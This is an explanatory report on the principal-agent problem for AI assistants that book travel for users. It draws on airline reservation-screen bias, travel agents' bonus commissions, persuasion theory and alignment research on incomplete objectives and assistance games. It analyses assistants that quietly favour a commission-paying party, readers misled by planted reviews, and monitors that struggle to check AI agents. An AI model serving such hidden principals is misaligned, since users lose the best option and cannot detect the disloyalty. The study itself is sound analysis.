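# The principal-agent problem for AI assistants that act on a user's behalf

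## How an agent can follow instructions and still fail its principal

The principal-agent problem arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for them and cannot fully see or control what the agent does. Patients rely on doctors in this way, shareholders on managers, and landlords on tenant farmers. Economists study how the agent's conduct comes to differ from what the principal wanted and what is lost as a result. The law of agency sets out the duties agents owe their principals.

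An AI assistant is software that searches, recommends or acts for a user, which makes the software the agent and the user the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's first agent of this kind appeared in January 2025. It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser, and could order groceries, reserve a table or book a flight. A user who asks such an assistant to book a quiet hotel near a conference for under $200 a night is also asking it to choose the hotel. The assistant can meet every condition in that request and still book a room that the user would have rejected after seeing the full list. It may have served someone else's interests, or it may have done its best for the user but relied on a poor list, a false review or a wrong guess about what the user likes.

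### Hidden action, hidden information and diverging interests

Ross (1973) stated the problem mathematically. The principal and the agent each have a utility function, the agent chooses from a set of feasible acts, and the payoff depends partly on chance. Ross thought examples were universal, including employment and even the relation between a state and its citizens.

These relationships are hard because the two parties know different things. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two forms of the problem. In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, and the result depends only partly on it. A landlord could infer a tenant's work from the harvest if nothing else affected it, but the weather also matters, so a poor crop is weak evidence of poor work. In a hidden-information problem, the agent has observed something that the principal has not,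 so the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is a central planner whose factories know their own capacity and have reason to understate it, since a lower target is easier to meet.

When an assistant books a hotel, the user can see the reservation but not which hotels the assistant compared, which reviews it read, or how hard it searched before it stopped.

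In the usual account, the agent's interests also diverge from the principal's. The doctor or the tenant makes the effort and the patient or the landlord benefits, so each agent has a reason to do less than the principal would like. But LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that in the economic framework conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. If both parties have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that gets even a self-interested agent to do what the principal wants. And if their incentives are identical but their information is not, the agent can still do something the principal does not want. LaCroix adds that a machine has no interests of its own, only an objective that people gave it. People cannot specify an objective completely,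 and an incomplete objective is enough to produce the problem.

Instructions leave gaps. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell, to whom, or how. Agency law expects a human agent to fill such gaps by reasonably inferring what the principal wants, and sometimes by going back to ask. But each question hands back some of the work the principal wanted to delegate. Assistance games, which model a machine that starts out unsure what a person wants, treat this trade-off formally. Kolt also relays a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that when a stated objective omits something people care about, an optimising system will often push the omitted thing to an extreme. For example, an assistant told only to find the cheapest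 hotel room may well find a very noisy one.

### Why the standard remedies transfer poorly

Economists' first remedy is incentive pay. The principal announces in advance a rule that ties the agent's fee to whatever the principal can observe of the result. Arrow uses the old example of sharecropping to show the compromise involved. A tenant paid a straight wage would have no reason to work harder. A fixed rent would provide that reason, but it would also put all the risk of weather and prices on someone too poor to bear it. A share of the crop gives the tenant some incentive to work harder while leaving part of the risk with the landowner.

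Tying pay to results has limits even for people. Arrow observed that the doctor-patient relationship fits the theory almost perfectly, yet the doctor's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers. He attributed this partly to the cost of writing, understanding and verifying a contract with many conditions. He also thought that professional ethics and reputation provide much of the motivation that comes from money in the models.

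Incentive pay suits software less well than it suits people. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever they are programmed to maximise. A share of the savings on a hotel room won't motivate a program that has no use for money. A developer could build an assistant that did value its own resources, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that such a program would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. That objection seems decisive for ordinary purposes. Kolt also objects that pay acts on motivation, while AI agents often fail for lack of competence, as when they misread a cancellation policy.

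Incentives still have a role. The provider, the company that trains the model or runs the assistant, responds to money and reputation as other companies do. Developers also train many models with a numerical signal called a reward. But the provider sets that signal, usually before the user types anything, so it is not a contract between the user and the assistant. Incentive design therefore happens at the level of the provider, whose interests may differ from the user's.

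The second remedy is monitoring, through supervision, audits and performance reviews. Kolt notes that complete monitoring is rarely possible even with human agents, because it costs too much or requires the skill that the principal hired the agent to supply. AI agents are harder still to monitor because they act quickly and in large volume. Drawing on Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, Kolt adds that the plan is close to contradictory, because it asks people to check the performance of systems designed to outperform people.

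The user can confirm the hotel's price, dates and distance to the conference in a minute, but these checks cover only the hotel that the assistant chose. To find out whether a better one existed, the user would have to repeat the search, and delegating it would have saved nothing. A second AI system could do the checking. Kolt considers this promising but perilous, because the monitor is susceptible to the same faults as the system it monitors and its presence may lead people to trust both too much. Even a good monitor only finds problems, and someone still has to correct them.

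### A rule for the assistant's choice

A simple rule helps to keep the possible causes apart. Suppose the assistant behaves as follows:

> choose the option *a* in the menu *M* that maximises *E*(*a*; *d*, *e*) + *w* · *p*(*a*)

The menu *M* is the set of options the assistant sees, which may be smaller than the set that exists. *E* is the assistant's estimate of what an option is worth to the user. That estimate depends on *e*, the evidence, which consists of rankings, reviews, prices, web pages and anything the assistant has stored about the user from earlier sessions. It also depends on *d*, the inherited defaults, which are choices or weightings that the user never specified and that training, configuration or a platform supplied instead. Some defaults are unavoidable, because nobody states a complete set of preferences before booking a room.

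In the last term, *p*(*a*) is the payment that option *a* brings to someone other than the user. The recipient might be the provider or an operator, which is a business that deploys a provider's model under its own standing instructions. The weight the agent gives this payment when choosing is *w*. An agent is faithful when *w* = 0, meaning that nobody else's gain affects its decision. At *w* = 1, an agent counts a dollar to the outside party as much as a dollar's worth of value to the user.

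The rule describes behaviour, and a language model need not contain such a sum. An assistant whose bookings drift towards hotels that pay a commission behaves as if *w* were above zero, even if it neither wants nor receives the money. An assistant with no self-interest can therefore still be disloyal by serving the wrong party, although its lack of self-interest can look like a guarantee of loyalty. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the phrase "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose aims an assistant may serve while it appears to work for the user alone.

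### Four ways to book the wrong hotel

Suppose three hotels exist. Hotel A is worth 100 to the user, B 80 and C 60, in the same units as the payments. The user's loss is the value of the best hotel that exists minus the value of the one the assistant books. If all three are on the menu, the estimates are accurate and *w* = 0, the assistant books A and the loss is zero. The table gives four departures from this case.

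| What has changed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | *w* | What would bring A back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is missing from the menu | none | 80 | 60 | 0 | A fuller list |
| An inherited default favours central hotels | 75 | 85 | 60 | 0 | A question about location |
| Planted reviews raise the estimate of B by 30 | 100 | 110 | 60 | 0 | Better evidence about B |
| B pays a commission of 30 | 100 | 80 + 30 = 110 | 60 | 1 | A weight of zero on the commission |

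All four assistants book hotel B, and the user loses 20 each time. Only the assistant that counts the commission is unfaithful. The other three give no weight to anyone else's gain and pick the best hotel for the user as far as they can tell.

The user can't tell from the booking which of these things happened. Even the final scores may not show it, because planted reviews and a commission both produce 100, 110 and 60. The assistant that read the planted reviews rates B at 110 for the user, while the one that counts the commission rates B at 80 for the user, adds 30 for the commission and books it anyway. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, found something similar for human agents: replacing the self-seeking agent of standard theory with an honest and dutiful one left the predictions essentially the same, with one exception. Behaviour that looks like self-dealing may therefore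 have another cause.

To find out whether the commission caused the booking, someone has to remove it while keeping the menu and the reviews the same. If the assistant then switches from B to A, the commission changed the choice. If the booking stays the same, the assistant may still be giving the commission some weight. B outscores A only when 80 + 30*w* exceeds 100, which requires *w* to be above two thirds. An assistant with *w* = 0.5 scores B at 95 and books A, so the user gets the best hotel even though the agent is not faithful. If B's true worth were 90, the same assistant would score it at 105 and book it. Moderate disloyalty therefore shows up in close decisions, and a run of good bookings where one hotel was clearly best is weak evidence against it.

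The rule also limits how much the user can lose from disloyalty alone. With a full menu and accurate estimates, the assistant passes over A for B only if the weighted commission is at least as large as the difference in their value to the user, so the user can never lose more than *w* times the commission. Losses from an incomplete menu have no such limit. If both A and B are missing, a perfectly loyal assistant books C and the user loses 40, which is more than the largest loss the commission of 30 could have caused. Ranking the four failures by how blameworthy they look would therefore be a mistake.

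Several causes can also operate at once. If A is missing and B pays a commission, a regulator who bans the commission will not change the booking.

### Disloyalty, misspecification, incompetence and informational capture

An assistant is disloyal when *w* is above zero, meaning it gives weight to someone else's benefit when it decides on the user's behalf.

Misspecification means that the assistant pursues an objective other than what the user wants, because the instruction was incomplete or a default filled the gap badly. The extra weight on central hotels is an example for this user, but the same default would give better estimates for someone who likes to stay in the centre.

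An incompetent assistant has the right objective and access to sound evidence, but mishandles that evidence. For example, it might read a price in the wrong currency, or stop at the first page of results when the right option was on the second.

This report uses "informational capture" as a working term for an agent's situation when it serves its principal but chooses from options, or relies on evidence, that parties with other interests have shaped. Planted reviews are a clear example. The missing hotel may be another, but we can't tell from the numbers in the table, because the answer depends on why it was missing. If a booking site left A out because A would not pay for placement, the assistant was captured. If the site's database failed that afternoon, the user was unlucky, and if the assistant gave up too early, it was incompetent.

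These categories have soft edges, and the one between incompetence and capture is the softest. An assistant that believes thirty identical reviews from a single evening has met a manipulator and has also read carelessly. How much scepticism to expect depends on what a competent system could detect at the time, so the line will move as detection improves. (In law, roughly speaking, a duty of care governs diligence of this sort, and a separate duty of loyalty governs conflicts of interest.)

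A more serious difficulty is that a "faithful" assistant can still be part of a disloyal arrangement, because faithfulness as defined here is a property of the assistant's choice, not of the company behind it. Suppose a provider trains its assistant to favour central hotels because they pay the provider. The assistant ignores the payment when it books, so *w* is zero and the scores are 75, 85 and 60, the same as with the innocent default. But the provider's interest has already entered through *d*. Stocker and Lehr worry about this kind of influence, in which outside parties shape an agent's objective where the user cannot detect it, and the user goes on believing in an "exclusive control" that does not exist.

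The word "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where it describes agencies that end up serving the industries they oversee. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) describes older accounts of capture as mostly depending on officials who respond to contributions or the promise of a later job, which is a positive *w* in the choice rule. Engstrom (2013) describes a newer idea, "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry persuades regulators to think as it does. That resembles a change in *d*, because the official sincerely pursues the public good but has absorbed the industry's view of what it is. Diagnosis is no easier here than with the hotels. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro warns that even deciding whether an agency has been captured can be complicated.

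What Wagner calls "information capture" is a good precedent in one respect, because it can skew a decision even when the official making it is loyal. Wagner argues that it flourishes when officials are determined to resist, and that it can occur when the dominant party is not trying to manipulate anyone.

Wagner, however, describes a different mechanism, which is too much information. American agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law puts almost no limit on how much anyone may submit. A well-funded industry can send so much technical material that agency staff struggle to keep up and public interest groups, which cannot afford to read it all, drop out. The industry need not persuade anybody if it can wear the others down. The agency is left with a lopsided record and, like a captured assistant, decides from material that one side has supplied. But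 the agency's record is lopsided because of the volume of material and the expense of reading it, whereas the assistant's menu may be short, easy to read and wrong. The remedies are also nearly opposite. Wagner wants filters that make participants condense what they submit, but when an assistant sees only B and C, someone with a reason to leave A out has already filtered too much.

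## Travel agents and the airlines' reservation screens

From the mid-1970s, American travel agents increasingly chose flights for their customers from lists compiled by airlines. Airlines had developed computer systems for their own reservations in the 1950s and 1960s, according to 1988 testimony by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. By the mid-1970s, the GAO said, it was apparent that travel agents could also book on these systems from terminals in their offices. American Airlines called its system Sabre, and United called its system Apollo.

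Agents soon depended on these terminals, because the deregulation of 1978 multiplied the fares they had to track. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) reports that by 1983 travel agents booked about 60 percent of flights, and that agencies with a computer system brought in nearly 90 percent of the revenue from those bookings. Apollo and Sabre together handled 70 percent of the domestic revenue that agents booked. In many cities, especially smaller ones, a single system handled more than 70 percent.

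### Seven lines on a screen

A screen showed only about seven lines, and an agent had to call up another screen to see more flights. The software therefore had to select and rank flights, and the airline that owned the system decided how. Before 1984 every airline-owned system favoured its owner, according to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997). The Christian Science Monitor, in *Buying airline tickets requires a sharp eye for computer 'bias'* (1982), described an agent who asks Sabre for flights from Chicago to Los Angeles and gets a first screen dominated by American, although the other airlines had paid to be listed.

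Agents were most likely to book the first flight on the list. The Department of Transportation gave two reasons: the first flight was often the one that best met the customer's needs, and it also sold better merely because it was first. A federal audit of 1999 relays a claim, from a source it does not name, that agents made 85 percent of ticket sales from the first screen. That figure can't separate the two reasons, since a perfectly honest screen would also put the good flights at the top. (Experimenters who study AI shopping agents get round this by shuffling the order.)

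A 1983 analysis for United came closer to measuring the effect of owning the system. It concluded that equipping a travel agent with Apollo instead of another airline's system would raise United's revenues by 13 percent. United later argued that only about half of this was added ticket sales, and that the rest was business it would have lost if the agent had switched to a competitor's system. GAO thought the data too poor to determine the size of the effect. The analysis also compared two systems that each favored its owner, so it does not measure the effect relative to a neutral screen.

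Robert Crandall, then president of American, acknowledged the practice in testimony to Congress. He called the preferential display of American's flights, and the market share it brought, the "competitive raison d'etre" for building Sabre at all (Petzinger, 1996, quoted in Sandvig, 2014). In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig asks why anyone would build and run an expensive algorithm if they could not bias it in their own favour. The question has some force, since somebody had to pay for the system, and the same question applies to Amazon's control of its own shop. But travellers were not party to this arrangement and may not have known about it.

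A travel agent who had no stake in American and worked down the Sabre list in good faith would still have sold too many American tickets. This is a fairly pure case of informational capture because, in the terms of the hotel example, *w* was zero and the fault was in the menu and the evidence.

### The rules of 1984 and the ways round them

The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's economic regulator, adopted rules in August 1984 that took effect in November. It had found that travel agencies and their customers could neither prevent biased displays nor offset their effect. The other airlines couldn't prevent them either, because few could do without a system that so many agents relied on.

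The main rule barred a system from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights. Another required a system to use a minimum number of connecting airports when it built itineraries, so that it could not drop a competitor's connections by ignoring the airport where they met. The rules also required owners to share the systems' data at a reasonable cost and to charge all airlines booking fees on the same terms. They did not prescribe an order for the flights. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 1985 and accepted that the regulator could ban a practice that tended to deceive without proving that it had deceived anyone.

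Several owners found other ways to favour themselves. The rules covered only each system's principal display, so some systems offered agents a second, biased one. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, did not add a ban on these to the rules until 1992. An owner could also choose a ranking criterion that named no airline but favoured its own flights. One such criterion led to a dispute at Denver, where Frontier Airlines flew jets in competition with a commuter airline that flew turboprops and sold its seats under United's code. United's system, Apollo, ranked connections within one airline above connections between two, and it counted the commuter airline and United as one. A connection from Frontier to United therefore appeared lower in the list, and Frontier claimed that many agents never learned of it.

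That criterion had some basis, because most travellers did prefer to stay with one airline. The Department of Transportation declined to ban it in 1992, partly for this reason, and in 1997 only required each system to offer one display that did not use it. The department also doubted that there was a single best way to display flights. Without an agreed correct order, a regulator has to identify bias from its effects or from evidence of intent. Evidence of intent does sometimes emerge. American once asked the department to reduce the weight that other systems gave to elapsed travel time, and the department noted that the airline's internal documents showed this factor pushing American's flights down the list.

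An airline that owned a reservation system could have an advantage even if the system ranked flights without bias. In 1992 GAO pointed out that a system shared hardware and software with its owner's internal reservations, which could make the owner's flights easier and more reliable to book. Some people also spoke of a "halo effect", a travel agent's automatic preference for the airline that supplied the terminal.

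### Why the rules ended

The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of the rules expire on January 31, 2004, and the ban on display bias on July 31. By then every American airline that had controlled a system had sold its interest, which removed what the department considered the main reason for the rules. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites. *Impact of Changes in the Airline Ticket Distribution Industry*, a 2003 federal report, found that the share of tickets booked online grew from 7 percent in 1999 to 30 percent in 2002.

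A reservation system that is independent of the airlines has one less motive for bias, but it can still sell the top line to whichever airline pays most. The department named the sale of bias as the one way the systems might still distort competition between airlines. It kept the ban on bias for six more months because it expected that some systems might otherwise start to bias their displays at once.

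After the repeal, neutrality rested largely on private contracts. The larger airlines had clauses against bias in their agreements with Sabre, according to the industry blog Cranky Flier (*American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy*, 2021). American had built Sabre and defended its bias as a virtue, but it now sued, alleging that Sabre's new display favoured Delta and would "omit, hide, or misrepresent" some of American's products (Skift, 2021). Such contracts protect airlines with bargaining power but do little for small airlines, and travellers are not parties to them.

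In 2016, the Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* brought back federal rules in a weaker form. It prohibited airlines and ticket agents from biasing their flight search results without disclosing it. The accompanying regulation, *Electronic Airline Information Systems*, contained this ban and set minimum disclosure requirements for biased displays. A seller could apparently favour an airline as long as it told the customer.

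### Bonus commissions

Some travel agents had a reason of their own to favour an airline. Airlines paid agents a base commission, which most airlines cut from 10 to 8 percent of the domestic fare between 1995 and 1997. Since the rate was standard across the industry, it gave agents little reason to prefer one airline to another. Some airlines also paid "overrides", bonuses for meeting sales targets. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on Travel Agent Commission Overrides* (1999), the audit already mentioned, describes how overrides worked.

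One airline's contract raised an agency's bonus rate when the agency reached a sales target, and the higher rate then applied to all of its sales for the period. Suppose the bonus is 1 percent of total sales if they are below $1.1 million and 2 percent otherwise. An agency that has sold $1,090,000 of tickets is due $10,900. If it sells another $10,000, it is due $22,000, so those last tickets add $11,100 to its bonus, more than the passengers paid for them.

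The auditors cite a trade survey in which 52 percent of agencies had received overrides in 1997. Of those, 69 percent, or a little over a third of all agencies, said they usually or sometimes booked a specific airline to earn them. Most of the large agencies GAO had interviewed for an earlier report estimated that customers deferred to the agent about a quarter of the time, and that overrides then tended to decide between otherwise equal options.

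There is much less evidence that this harmed travellers. The auditors received no direct evidence that agencies had misled clients. The Department of Justice had investigated overrides from 1994 to 1996, using subpoenas and test calls to agencies, but its results were inconclusive. An override that only decides between equally suitable flights does not harm the traveller. But the contracts were secret, and one airline could terminate its agreement if any outsider learned the terms. Agencies also kept no record of what a passenger had asked for or why the agent chose a flight, so harm would have been hard to find even if it was common.

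By the time of the audit, federal rules required the systems to supply neutral displays but left agencies free to alter what they received. Agencies could buy software that initially showed only a preferred airline's seats. An employee could then truthfully tell a customer that a flight was "the only one showing on my screen". The screen might look just like Sabre's in 1982, but now the agency had arranged it to earn a bonus. In the choice rule, *w* was above zero, and the agency acted on it by distorting the menu. Requiring the airlines' systems to be neutral could not prevent this, just as a ban on overrides would not have fixed the original Sabre screen.

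The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General recommended that agents disclose override payments and any biasing software. It preferred disclosure to banning the payments because disclosure was less intrusive and, it thought, would bring most of the same benefits.

### A loyal agent and a designed display

Kamenica (2019), a survey of the theory of persuasion, lists three ways to influence what someone does: change their incentives, make an action easier, or provide them with information. Overrides change incentives, and the display provides information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how much a party can gain from information alone when the person receiving it is rational and knows where it comes from. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. The same numbers can be used in an example about flights.

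Suppose the system owner's flight is best for the traveller on 30 trips out of 100, and a rival's flight is best on the other 70. The travel agent wants only to book the best flight, so the agent books the owner's flight when the probability that it is best is at least 0.5, with ties going to the owner. The owner wants the booking whether or not its flight is best. The agent learns about the flights only from whether the display puts the owner's flight first.

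| Display | Trips on which the agent books the owner's flight | Trips on which the traveller gets the best flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Honest: the owner's flight is first only when it is best | 30 | 100 |
| The owner's optimal display | 60 | 70 |
| The owner's flight is always first, and the agent knows this | 0 | 70 |
| The owner's flight is always first, and the agent believes the display is honest | 100 | 30 |

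The owner's optimal display puts the owner's flight first on all 30 trips where that flight is best. On the other 70, it does so with probability 3/7, which adds another 30 trips. The agent therefore sees the owner's flight at the top 60 times, and it is the best flight on 30 of them. That probability of 0.5 is just high enough for the agent to book it. On the remaining 40 trips, the agent knows that the rival's flight is better.

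No display can do better than this for the owner. Let *b* be the share of trips on which the agent books the owner's flight. The agent books it only when the agent's probability that it is the best flight is at least 0.5. A rational agent's probabilities are correct on average, so the owner's flight must be best on at least 0.5*b* of all trips. It is best on only 0.3 of them, so *b* cannot exceed 0.6.

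The traveller gets the best flight on 70 trips, the same number as with no display, even though the agent is loyal, knows the odds and reasons correctly. The display helps on 30 trips by revealing that the owner's flight is best, but it leads the agent to book a worse flight on another 30. With an honest display, the traveller would have got the best flight every time.

### What the result depends on

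A traveller is assured of doing no worse than with no display only if the agent knows how the display orders flights. If the owner's flight is always first, its position carries no information, and an agent who knows this will ignore it. The airlines' crude displays of the early 1980s should therefore have had no effect on the agent in the model. They evidently brought in bookings, so either real agents did not discount the order enough or they didn't have time to look further. An agent who trusts the order does far worse, as the last row of the table shows, though real agents would rarely have done that badly, since their screens also gave details of the flights.

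The owner also has to be committed to the rule. If it could decide what to put first after looking at each trip, it would always choose its own flight, the agent would expect this, and the display would sell nothing. Frechette (2017) presented an experiment in which commitment is a matter of degree. The sender announces a rule and may secretly revise it after learning the facts, and the receiver sees a message from the announced rule with probability ρ. In the flight example, every revised display puts the owner's flight first. The owner can allow for this by announcing a more honest rule, and it still gets its 60 bookings as long as ρ is at least 4/7. Below that, the agent never books the owner's flight, even if the owner announces a completely honest rule. Software that applies the same ranking to every search probably gives an owner enough commitment, at least while somebody would notice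 a change.

The owner also has to know how often its flight is best. If its flight were best on only 20 trips in 100 and it used the display designed for 30, the probability that the flight was best when listed first would be about 0.37, and the agent would book nothing. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor with a similar problem, who knows how often the court convicts but not how often defendants are guilty. An owner unsure of the odds has a reason to make its display more honest than the optimal one, because listing its flight first even slightly too often would lose it every booking.

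The agent's loyalty matters too, even though a loyal agent does no better with a display than without one. Suppose an override is worth 0.2 to the agent, on a scale where booking the best flight is worth 1. The agent now books the owner's flight once the probability that it is the best reaches 0.4. Without a display that probability is only 0.3, so the override changes nothing and the traveller still gets the best flight on 70 trips. But if the owner designs the display for the new threshold, the agent books the owner's flight 75 times, 45 of them wrongly, and the traveller gets the best flight on only 55 trips. With only the display or only the override, the traveller would still have got the best flight on at least 70.

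On these numbers, disclosure, which the auditors recommended in 1999 and the department adopted for displays in 2016, also seems to have a limit. Telling a trusting agent exactly how the display works could raise the traveller's good bookings from 30 to 70, though a bare notice that the display is biased would probably achieve less. The owner can then switch to the optimal display, disclose that too, and keep its 60 bookings. To get from 70 towards 100, the agent needs either a less biased display or a source of flight information that the owner does not control.

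## Assistance games and incomplete contracts

The travel agent in the flight example knew that the traveller wanted the best flight and lacked only information about the flights. An AI assistant usually has to guess at both what the user wants and the facts about the options. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, have built several models of an agent that does not know its principal's full objective. In most of these models, the agent does better if it treats its instructions as incomplete and asks when it is unsure. Asking only works if the user can give a good answer, and a user who has read the same reviews as the assistant may not be able to.

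### Why instructions are incomplete

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people can rarely write one. Even an order as specific as 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday for $200, leaves some terms unstated. The buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop.

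Some gaps in contracts come from the cost of writing and verifying terms, which Arrow also noted, and others arise because people can't foresee everything. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it once more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that most of these reasons also apply to the rewards that developers set for machines. Like the parties to a contract, developers overlook things and limit their effort, and they don't know how to express some goals as rewards. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

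Law and custom fill the gaps in a contract between people, but not those in a robot's reward function. If a developer rewards a robot only for moving boxes across a room, the robot will knock over a vase that has appeared in its path. A person working on the same terms walks around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Someone who breaks it may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Neither party had to think of vases in advance, because both could predict how other people would judge the breakage.

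A developer could penalize a robot carrying boxes for breaking a vase, but nobody would care about the vase if the boxes contained medical equipment that patients urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that a machine needs to be able to predict what a community would condemn. They regard this as a different research problem from learning one person's preferences.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" was written in 2018 with narrowly trained robots in mind. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and can often fill gaps in its instructions much as a person would, which probably narrows the difference between it and a human agent. But the model doesn't have to pay for what it breaks, and it fills the gaps with defaults learned from that writing, which may suit other people better than this user.

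A user might respond by giving the assistant strong incentives on whatever is easy to measure, such as price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount economic work showing how this can backfire. A repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs they need, because the shop can count repairs more easily than it can check a diagnosis. It can be better to use a weaker reward for the measurable task so that the task that is harder to measure does not suffer.

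### Optimising only part of what a user wants

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how much a person can lose when a machine's objective is incomplete. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so the machine cannot increase them all indefinitely. The person gives the machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step to better meet that objective.

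Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could slightly reduce an unmentioned attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective does mention, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose a user has $625 to spend on hotel and flight upgrades for a trip. Spending *h* dollars on the hotel and *f* dollars on the flight is worth √*h* + √*f* to the user, so each extra dollar on either one adds less value than the dollar before it. The current plan spends $49 on the hotel and $576 on the flight. The user asks the assistant for the best possible hotel and doesn't mention the flight.

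| Spent on hotel | Spent on flight | Hotel score, √*h* | Value to the user, √*h* + √*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49 | $576 | 7 | 31 |
| $225 | $400 | 15 | 35 |
| $400 | $225 | 20 | 35 |
| $576 | $49 | 24 | 31 |
| $625 | $0 | 25 | 25 |

The early changes help because the original plan spent too little on the hotel. The later ones leave the user worse off than at the start, even though the hotel score rises at every step.

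Driving an attribute to its minimum does not always leave the user worse off. A user who cared twice as much about the hotel would value the original plan at 38 and the final one at 50. The second theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, with some technical conditions. Second, at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the user's utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the machine uses. In the example, spending on the flight cannot fall below zero, so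 the loss stops at 6. An assistant that could also replace a direct flight with two connections could do more damage.

The theorem concerns optimisation that continues indefinitely, whereas an assistant choosing a hotel picks from a finite list and stops. For such an assistant, the theorem is better read as a warning about optimising very hard for a few stated criteria. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites it among works on limiting optimisation power.

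Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is to forbid the machine from changing anything the objective leaves out. In the example, this would protect the flight, but the budget is already spent, so the assistant could not improve the hotel either. The other is to let the person revise the objective along the way. An attentive user would stop the assistant when each upgrade gets $312.50, at a value of about 35.4. They prove that revision brings steady improvement as long as the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react. They also assume that the person sees the true state of the world at each check. A user who knows the flight only from the airline's flattering description could easily stop too late.

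### Treating the instruction as evidence

An assistant might avoid some of this damage by considering why the user gave that particular instruction. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a machine treat its stated objective as evidence about the true one. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The reward doesn't mention lava because the engineer never considered it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive into any lava in its way. A robot using inverse reward design infers that a reward penalising lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so it can't tell which reward the engineer meant. If it plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

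The machine uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's true objective *w*\* from the stated objective *w*. The method assumes that the person states *w* with a probability proportional to exp(*βV*), where *V* measures how good the behaviour produced by *w* would be, judged by *w*\*, in the setting the person had in mind. A higher *β* means the person is assumed to be more likely to choose a stated objective that produces good behaviour in that setting.

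Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel. The assistant initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the user minds noise. The cheapest hotel is noisy, and the cheapest quiet one costs $10 more. Choosing the noisy hotel over the quiet one leaves the user $10 better off if they don't mind noise, and the equivalent of $50 worse off if they do.

If the user wrote the instruction while looking at a list of quiet hotels, "cheapest" and "cheapest quiet" would have meant the same booking. The wording is then no evidence about whether the user minds noise, so the probability that they do stays at one half, and the noisy hotel is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −$20 relative to the quiet one. The assistant should book the quiet hotel or ask. If the user was instead looking at these two hotels, knew which was noisy, and still wrote "cheapest", the wording is evidence. With *β* = 0.05, a user who minds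 noise would write that about 8 percent of the time, and one who doesn't, about 62 percent. The probability that this user minds noise falls to about 11 percent, and the noisy hotel is worth about $3.50 more than the quiet one.

The same word thus leads to different bookings depending on what the user had seen. An assistant that is wrong about what the user saw will misread what the user wants. For instance, if the booking site had hidden the complaints about noise, an assistant that didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the user didn't mind noise.

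People also differ in how carefully they choose their words. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a literal-minded robot working with a human who is trying to teach it does better than a robot that expects teaching from a human who isn't trying to teach. This suggests that an assistant should be cautious about reading meaning into what a hurried user left out.

### The assistance game

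Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put these ideas into a general model, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a machine. At each step, both see the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did. A parameter *θ* describes what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on *θ*.

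The machine's payoff is the human's payoff, so *w* in the choice rule is zero by construction, and the whole problem comes from the machine's lack of information. The shared payoff gives the machine a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it.

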